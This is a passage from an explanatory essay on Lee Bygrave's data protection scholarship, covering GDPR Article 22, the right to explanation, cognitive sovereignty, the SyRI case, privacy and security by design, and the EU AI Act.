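A more basic objection is that Article 22 protects people from the wrong thing. Kamarinou, Millard and Singh argued in 2016 that machines might soon overcome some limitations of human decision-makers and make demonstrably fair decisions. They thought people should perhaps have a right, in some contexts, to appeal to a machine against a human's decision.

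Bygrave replies that Article 22 covers only machine decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which he thinks need special scrutiny. But this doesn't really answer the objection, since fairness matters most in these decisions. If a machine is less biased than a loan officer, applicants have more to gain from it than from a fairer choice of advertisements.

Bygrave's argument from dignity, which he developed further in "Minding the Machine v2.0" (2019), is a better answer. On this view, even if the machine made fewer mistakes, people should be able to take part in decisions that significantly affect them, and other people should remain responsible for those decisions.

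Even so, some applicants may reasonably prefer a machine's decision, especially if they expect prejudice from a human. Under Bygrave's reading of Article 22, they could choose not to object, but the CJEU's reading allows a decision by machine alone only if an exception applies, such as the applicant's explicit consent.

### The right to an explanation

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR gives people no legally binding right to an explanation of a particular automated decision after it has been made. Only the preamble explicitly mentions such an explanation, and the list of safeguards in Article 22 leaves it out. Other articles require the controller to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". But some of this information is due before any decision exists, and Wachter and her colleagues thought the wording required only a general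 description of how the system works.

Bygrave found the right in several provisions read together. People are entitled to meaningful information about the logic behind automated decisions when the controller collects their data and when they ask for access under GDPR Article 15. They can also contest the decision, and he argued that a fair review requires reasons. The GDPR also requires all processing to be fair and transparent. The argument about contesting the decision is the strongest, because a rejected borrower can hardly challenge a refusal effectively without knowing what caused it.

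The CJEU used much the same argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information indicating that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not properly explained the assessment, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling, so she went back to court.

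The CJEU held that GDPR Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism behind an automated decision worked and of the result it produced in their case. Without this, they could not properly use their right under Article 22 to contest the decision. The court's current interpretation supports Bygrave's position on this question over that of Wachter and her colleagues.

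An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the company to disclose its mathematical formula, among other things. The CJEU thought a complex formula would not be a sufficient explanation, because most people could not understand it. The company must explain in plain language which of the person's data it used and how. Companies cannot use the complexity of their systems as a reason to refuse. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed this kind of explanation with Chris Russell in 2018.

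A company also cannot withhold information simply by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The ruling is close to the compromise Bygrave described in 2022, in which neither the person's interest in understanding nor the company's interest in secrecy overrides the other.

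In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Edwards and Veale argued that an explanation of an automated decision often would not solve people's problem, and that people usually wish the decision had not happened. They also noted that individual rights are poorly suited to harms that come from how a system classifies whole groups. Bygrave agrees that explanations do not prevent unfairness by themselves, and thinks that people may get more from their rights to obtain human review and contest the decision.

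### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The new text would list the cases in which fully automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. The first change is compatible with the CJEU's view that Article 22 is a ban. The second would weaken the ban, because a lender's use of automation could count as necessary even if its staff could assess the application themselves.

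The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, seemed unwilling to accept this. Their first compromise text appeared to drop the changes to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations. EDRi welcomed this. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that a later draft restated the right in its preamble, with exceptions.

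The Council agreed on its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that negotiations between the institutions could begin once the European Parliament had settled its own position. By then, members of the Parliament had more than 1,000 proposed amendments on the GDPR and electronic privacy to work through, according to *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy group noyb. The Commission's version of Article 22 could still return in the negotiations.

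## Understanding AI systems and building rules into their design

The right to an explanation covers specific decisions about individuals. In his 2022 chapter, Bygrave argues that it rests on a wider interest he calls cognitive sovereignty, a person's ability and entitlement to understand their surroundings, and their own place in them, with reasonable accuracy. This understanding is especially important where it affects the choices a person can make. Nobody can understand everything, so how much a person can expect to understand depends on the situation.

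Machine learning makes AI systems harder to understand. In older "expert systems", programmers wrote fixed rules, such as refusing a loan to anyone below a certain income, and a person could follow the decision by reading them. A machine learning system finds patterns in sample data and adjusts itself in response to feedback. Its calculations may become so complex that even experts cannot interpret them, and many organisations keep their algorithms secret.

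Bygrave warns against exaggerating the problem of opacity. A simple decision tree is easier to explain than a neural network, and many government systems, such as those that calculate welfare benefits, apply fixed rules and have little need for machine learning. He points out that human decisions can be opaque too, citing the cronyism behind the allocation of childcare places in France. He also notes that many computer scientists are working on ways to explain their systems. As of late 2026, researchers can partly trace how the models behind chatbots arrive at an answer, but they cannot yet fully explain how such a model works.

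### Beck's idea and Bygrave's version

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck wrote about a loss of cognitive sovereignty (*Wissenssouveränität*) in his 1986 book on the "risk society". He argued that people in modern societies can no longer judge for themselves what is dangerous. A shopper cannot see or taste traces of pesticide on a lettuce, for example, and has to rely on a laboratory to find them.

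Bygrave discussed the idea briefly in his 2002 book, because people know little or nothing about some of the organisations that hold data on them. He thought data protection law should reduce this ignorance and so strengthen public trust. The rule against reusing data for incompatible purposes helps, since it lets people predict roughly what will happen to their data. But he did not develop the idea or apply it to machine learning, and few other scholars took it up.

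By 2022 Bygrave had also moved away from Beck on one point. Beck seemed to think that people had cognitive sovereignty only if they could assess their situation mainly by their own means. Bygrave considers this unrealistic because people depend on experts for much of what they know. In his view, people have cognitive sovereignty if they can obtain and use reliable expert knowledge. A rejected borrower, for example, doesn't need to understand statistics if a consumer adviser can explain the refusal to her. This version is more realistic than Beck's, but it makes a person's cognitive sovereignty depend partly on whom they know.

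Groups can also have an interest in understanding AI systems. A profession or an ethnic group may need to know how a system treats its members, even if no member has received a decision. Bygrave thinks, as he did in his 2002 book, that the argument from dignity is weaker for large companies.

That argument begins with the claim that people have dignity as sentient beings, and that self-awareness is part of that dignity. People learn who they are partly by seeing where they stand in relation to others, which requires some knowledge of the world. Machines that nobody can explain make this self-knowledge harder to acquire when they help decide where people stand. People are therefore entitled to machines that someone can explain to them. Bygrave adds the practical reason that people who don't understand their surroundings cannot protect themselves from danger.

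This is a good argument for explaining software that rates a jobseeker's prospects. It is much weaker for software that plans a parcel's route, because hardly anyone's sense of self depends on that. Bygrave accepts that the entitlement is a matter of degree and calls his account preliminary. The account gives legislators a reason to require explanations but doesn't specify how detailed they should be.

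### Does the idea need its own name?

Cognitive sovereignty concerns a person's understanding of the world outside their mind. It differs from cognitive liberty, the right to control one's own thinking, which protects the mind from interference. Each supports the other, since people who cannot think freely will struggle to understand their surroundings. The terms are easy to confuse, and in 2018 the legal scholar Karen Yeung used "cognitive sovereignty" for roughly what Bygrave calls cognitive liberty.

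Bygrave also distinguishes his idea from the values scholars usually invoke against AI. Suppose a recruitment website shows a woman only badly paid jobs. The site may respect at least part of her privacy by keeping her data confidential, and she is free to apply for any job she sees. But she will misjudge her position in the labour market if she doesn't know that software has filtered the list. Dignity is a reason to tell her, but it concerns her worth as a person rather than what she knows.

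Autonomy is harder to separate. Many people would say the woman cannot choose autonomously because the website has hidden some of her options. Bygrave accepts that the two depend on each other, so the distinction may matter little in cases like this one. It is more useful when a person has no choice to make, such as when she wants to know why an agency has already cut her benefits.

Bygrave himself asks whether the term is a "cumbersome, pretentious expression" for something simple. Norwegian scholars had written since the early 1970s about people's interest in "insight" into the use of their data, and Tal Zarsky, an Israeli law professor, had made a similar argument based on dignity in 2013. Bygrave concedes that "insight" or "awareness" could serve the same purpose, but he thinks a weightier term helps in arguments with organisations that appeal to trade secrets and intellectual property.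 The American lawyer Paul Freund had defended "privacy" in the same way, as a large concept to set against large claims such as freedom of the press.

This answer is frank, but it defends the term more as rhetoric than as analysis. The word "sovereignty" also has a drawback, because European politicians use "digital sovereignty" to mean control over technology. In his slides for a seminar in Canberra, *Cognitive Sovereignty, Machine Learning and Data Protection Rights*, Bygrave (2022) had to list this meaning among the things that cognitive sovereignty is not.

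### Where the GDPR falls short

Bygrave thinks the GDPR does a lot to support cognitive sovereignty in the decisions it covers. It requires "meaningful" information, which takes more than disclosure, since an organisation can disclose thousands of pages that nobody understands. He is also persuaded by Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé's argument that controllers must make their systems understandable from the design stage.

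The GDPR applies only to personal data, so it does not close the gap for group profiles that Bygrave pointed out in 2002, and it does little to help groups understand how others classify them. Bygrave notes that this gap is smaller than it seems, because the definition of personal data is broad and modern analysis can often link apparently anonymous data to individuals.

The GDPR also deals more with how organisations use and store information than with how they produce knowledge from it. A bank has to use relevant data, which should make it think about what it feeds into a credit model, but the rules do not directly cover how the model is built. If the bank buys the model from a software company, the bank is the controller when it assesses customers. The software company has duties under the GDPR only for the personal data it processes itself. Even engineers who want to follow the GDPR may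 struggle with its dense and often vague legal language.

Some critics go much further. Zarsky wrote in 2017 that the GDPR was incompatible with big data, the analysis of very large, fast-growing datasets. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier compared data protection law to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. One of their concerns is that the law requires companies to state a specific purpose before they analyse data, but companies often analyse it to see what they can find.

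Bygrave accepts that the law and big data are in tension but denies that they are bound to clash. He points out that the GDPR's principles are flexible, especially the requirement to process data fairly. Machine learning has continued to grow in Europe, which is consistent with his view that the GDPR doesn't stop innovation. This growth doesn't show that the principles work well, however, because it could also happen if companies ignored the rules and authorities failed to enforce them.

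Bygrave believes fairness goes beyond transparency and also protects people from discrimination and abuse of unequal power, though some scholars think it adds little to transparency. He gives the example of the International Baccalaureate Organization, which used an algorithm in 2020 to grade students who could not sit their exams because of the pandemic. Norway's data protection authority proposed in a draft decision to forbid this grading, partly because it considered it unfair.

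### SyRI and the "grey box"

Courts can also go beyond the GDPR and apply human rights law. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for tax and social security fraud. It combined data from different public agencies and produced reports on people it flagged as worth investigating. The government kept secret important details of how the system worked.

In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI. It relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and requires any state interference with it to be proportionate. The court held that a state that pioneers new technology has a "special responsibility" to strike a fair balance. The court found that the government had failed to do so because the system used large amounts of many kinds of data, the public knew too little about it, and the arrangements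 for reviewing it were inadequate. The secrecy also made it harder for the government to show that SyRI was proportionate.

The court did not decide whether SyRI made fully automated decisions under Article 22, because it could rule against the system without doing so. Bygrave sees an advantage in general standards like those the court applied, because they let courts avoid difficult arguments about what counts as a decision. He wonders whether such standards will make Article 22 less important in practice. The Dutch government did not appeal, and planned a replacement with better transparency and review.

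But Bygrave also sees a danger in relying on proportionality and fairness. A court might condemn a computer system as a black box, then give a judgment that is itself hard to understand because it doesn't explain how the court weighed vague interests against each other. He calls this "grey-box" decision-making. He proposes that courts and authorities explain their reasoning clearly, using the rules in Article 22 to make these general standards more specific.

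The judges in the SyRI case gave understandable reasons, so officials planning a new system could see that they had to be more open about it. But officials cannot tell from those reasons exactly how much data they may combine if they disclose everything. No formula could settle that in advance, and Bygrave recognises that proportionality judgments are hard to predict even though courts have long experience making them.

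### Building data protection into technology

Article 25 of the GDPR regulates design and is meant to prevent some of the failures that a court can stop only after a system has been built. Its first paragraph requires controllers to take technical and organisational measures, such as replacing names with codes, to put the principles of data protection into practice. They must do this both when they decide how to process data and while they process it. They may take into account the cost, the available technology and the risk to people.

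The second paragraph concerns default settings. A controller must ensure that, unless the person chooses otherwise, it processes only the data necessary for each purpose. This limits how much it collects, how long it keeps the data and who can see them. A social network, for example, may not make a new user's profile public unless the user chooses to. Bygrave (2017) observes in *Data Protection by Design and by Default* that this duty focuses more on results than the duty in the first paragraph, and apparently has no exception for cost.

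Bygrave sees the attraction of building rules into technology, which can control behaviour more effectively than a statute or contract and apply the rules before anyone suffers harm. In *I v Finland* (2008), a woman with HIV suspected that people without authorisation had read her records at a public hospital, but she could not prove it because the hospital had kept no proper log of who opened them. Finnish law allowed her to seek compensation, but the European Court of Human Rights held that this was not enough, as she needed "practical and effective protection" from the start. Bygrave concludes that the European Convention on Human Rights effectively requires data protection by design, at least for the confidentiality of health data.

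Bygrave nevertheless expected Article 25 of the GDPR to have a limited effect on how people develop technology. Its language is so vague that he compared it to encryption for readers without legal training. The article binds controllers, but other people make many of the basic design decisions. For example, the Internet Engineering Task Force and the World Wide Web Consortium write technical standards that affect huge amounts of personal data, but they are hardly controllers. The regulation's preamble merely encourages technology producers to take data protection into account. Bygrave doubted that controllers had enough market power to make these producers change their designs, especially when companies such as Google earned money from the data.

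He also thought it would be difficult to impose heavy penalties for breaches of such a general duty. In 2022, however, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta 265 million euros for infringing Article 25, after outsiders had collected Facebook users' data in bulk. The fine does not affect his point about the engineers and standards bodies that Article 25 does not bind. Bygrave thought the provision was valuable mainly for making organisations think about privacy and discuss it with engineers.

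### Security by design and cyber resilience

Since the GDPR, legislators and scholars have attached the words "by design" to many other aims. In his presentation *Security by Design*, Bygrave (2021) listed "ethics by design", "fair use by design" and "administrative law by design", and asked whether the term was being overused. A year later, he gave a lecture on this "design turn" in law. According to the University of Oslo's summary, he called the turn a sensible response to laws that have little effect in practice, but no "silver bullet", because designers and others involved often disagree or communicate badly.

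Security by design means planning a product's protection against attack before building it, instead of repairing weaknesses later. Bygrave supports legislation for this because the market gives manufacturers little reward for security. Buyers can't easily tell a secure camera from an insecure one, so they won't pay more for the secure one, and manufacturers often don't bear the full cost of a breach. Many software developers also release a product as soon as it works and improve it later, which leaves little time for planning. In a survey by Sarah Spiekermann and colleagues, about 40 percent of engineers did not think they were responsible for building in privacy and security.

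Deciding how secure a product must be is also difficult. Bygrave reads the GDPR as requiring the best reasonable effort, since nobody can guarantee complete security. The CJEU took a similar view in *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), after hackers had stolen data from Bulgaria's revenue agency. The court held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the agency's protection was inadequate, but that the agency must show its protection was adequate.

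Companies can also use security as an excuse. In 2010 Sony removed a feature that let PlayStation 3 owners install another operating system on their consoles. Sony cited security, but many owners suspected it wanted to protect its business, and some sued. Bygrave asks whose idea of security these measures promote, and whether governments could use them to justify more authoritarian policies. These concerns are good reasons to examine each measure, but they don't weaken the case for sensible ones, such as banning default passwords that are the same on every device.

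EU law has since moved towards regulating manufacturers directly. The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for products with digital elements. *“By design” principles considered harmful* notes that it turns the engineering principle of secure default settings into law. The Act will apply from 11 December 2027, according to the legal information service Lexis+. It partly closes the gap that Bygrave found in Article 25, but it concerns security and does not make manufacturers follow the GDPR's other principles.

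The act's name reflects another change in EU policy. Cybersecurity traditionally aims to protect a system from attack, while cyber resilience is the system's ability to keep working, or recover quickly, when an attack succeeds. Some people think resilience should become the main goal because attacks are unavoidable. In *Cyber Resilience versus Cybersecurity as Legal Aspiration*, Bygrave (2022) argues that policymakers should pursue both without giving resilience priority. For example, a hospital may quickly restore its computers after an attack, but this does not help patients whose records the attackers copied.

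He also finds resilience an elusive concept, and later research supports him. Gerrit Hornung, Lars Pfeiffer and Paul Zurawski published a legal study of the term in January 2026. *Lost in Translation*, a summary from emergenCITY, the German research center where Hornung and Pfeiffer work, suggests that "resilience" may be the least defined word in European cybersecurity.

### The AI Act

The AI Act deals with some of the gaps that Bygrave found in the GDPR. It applies whether or not a system uses personal data, and it puts many duties on "providers", the companies that develop AI systems and place them on the market. For high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, it regulates the quality of the data used in development. It gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output, even if a human made the final decision.

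In 2021, Bygrave gave a talk on human oversight under the Commission's proposal. In slides from February 2022, he noted that the proposal would require providers to design high-risk systems so that people could interpret and oversee them. But he asked who the overseers would be, how independent they had to be, and what expertise and training they needed. The proposal would also ban some harmful uses of "subliminal techniques", and he asked what that term meant.

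The final act answers some of these questions. Organisations that use high-risk systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. Providers must design the systems so that overseers can remain aware of their tendency to trust a machine too much. But the overseer can be an ordinary employee of the organisation that wants to use the system, so Bygrave's question about independence still applies. The ban on subliminal techniques now also covers deliberately manipulative or deceptive ones, so the exact meaning of "subliminal" matters less.

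In 2024 Bygrave gave a talk called "EU Regulation of Smart Robotics: Too Much, Too Soon?" The title leaves his answer open, but the VIROS team had wanted stronger protection against the psychological risks of care robots, which suggests that he did not always oppose more regulation.

Most AI systems are not high-risk under the EU's AI Act. Some are still subject to specific rules. Companies that provide chatbots, for example, must usually make clear to users that they are not talking to a human. For the rest, Article 95 requires the EU's AI Office and the member states to encourage voluntary codes of conduct. A company can use a code to adopt some of the high-risk requirements, or to commit to other aims such as saving energy or making its systems accessible to vulnerable people. Bygrave and Rebecca Schmidt examined the regulation of systems that are not high-risk in a chapter published in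 2025. *Balancing public interest, fundamental rights, and innovation* (Gille, Tropmann-Frick and Schomacker, 2024) also studies the codes, as part of the EU's attempt to govern everyday applications that can cause only limited harm.

In a 2024 talk, Bygrave asked whether the AI Act's voluntary codes of conduct for "low-risk" systems were "a case of no sticks, no carrots". The abstract, the University of Oslo's *Regulation of "low-risk" AI systems under the forthcoming AI Act* (2024), describes the talk as a critical look at the codes but doesn't include his conclusion. The phrase fits Article 95 well, because a company faces no penalty under the act for ignoring the codes and gains no legal advantage by adopting them. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a controller can use an approved certification to help show that it complies with Article 25. Adopting an AI Act code may even be riskier than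 ignoring it, because under EU consumer law a company that advertises its commitment to a code and then breaks it can be guilty of misleading customers.

A system labelled low-risk can still have a significant effect on cognitive sovereignty. Bygrave's 2022 chapter mentions social media news feeds as an example of automation that shapes how people see themselves and the world, but the AI Act does not generally treat them as high-risk. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users some protection by requiring platforms to state the main criteria behind their recommendations. For many other systems, the AI Act lets companies choose whether to explain anything further. The Commission must evaluate the voluntary codes by August 2028.
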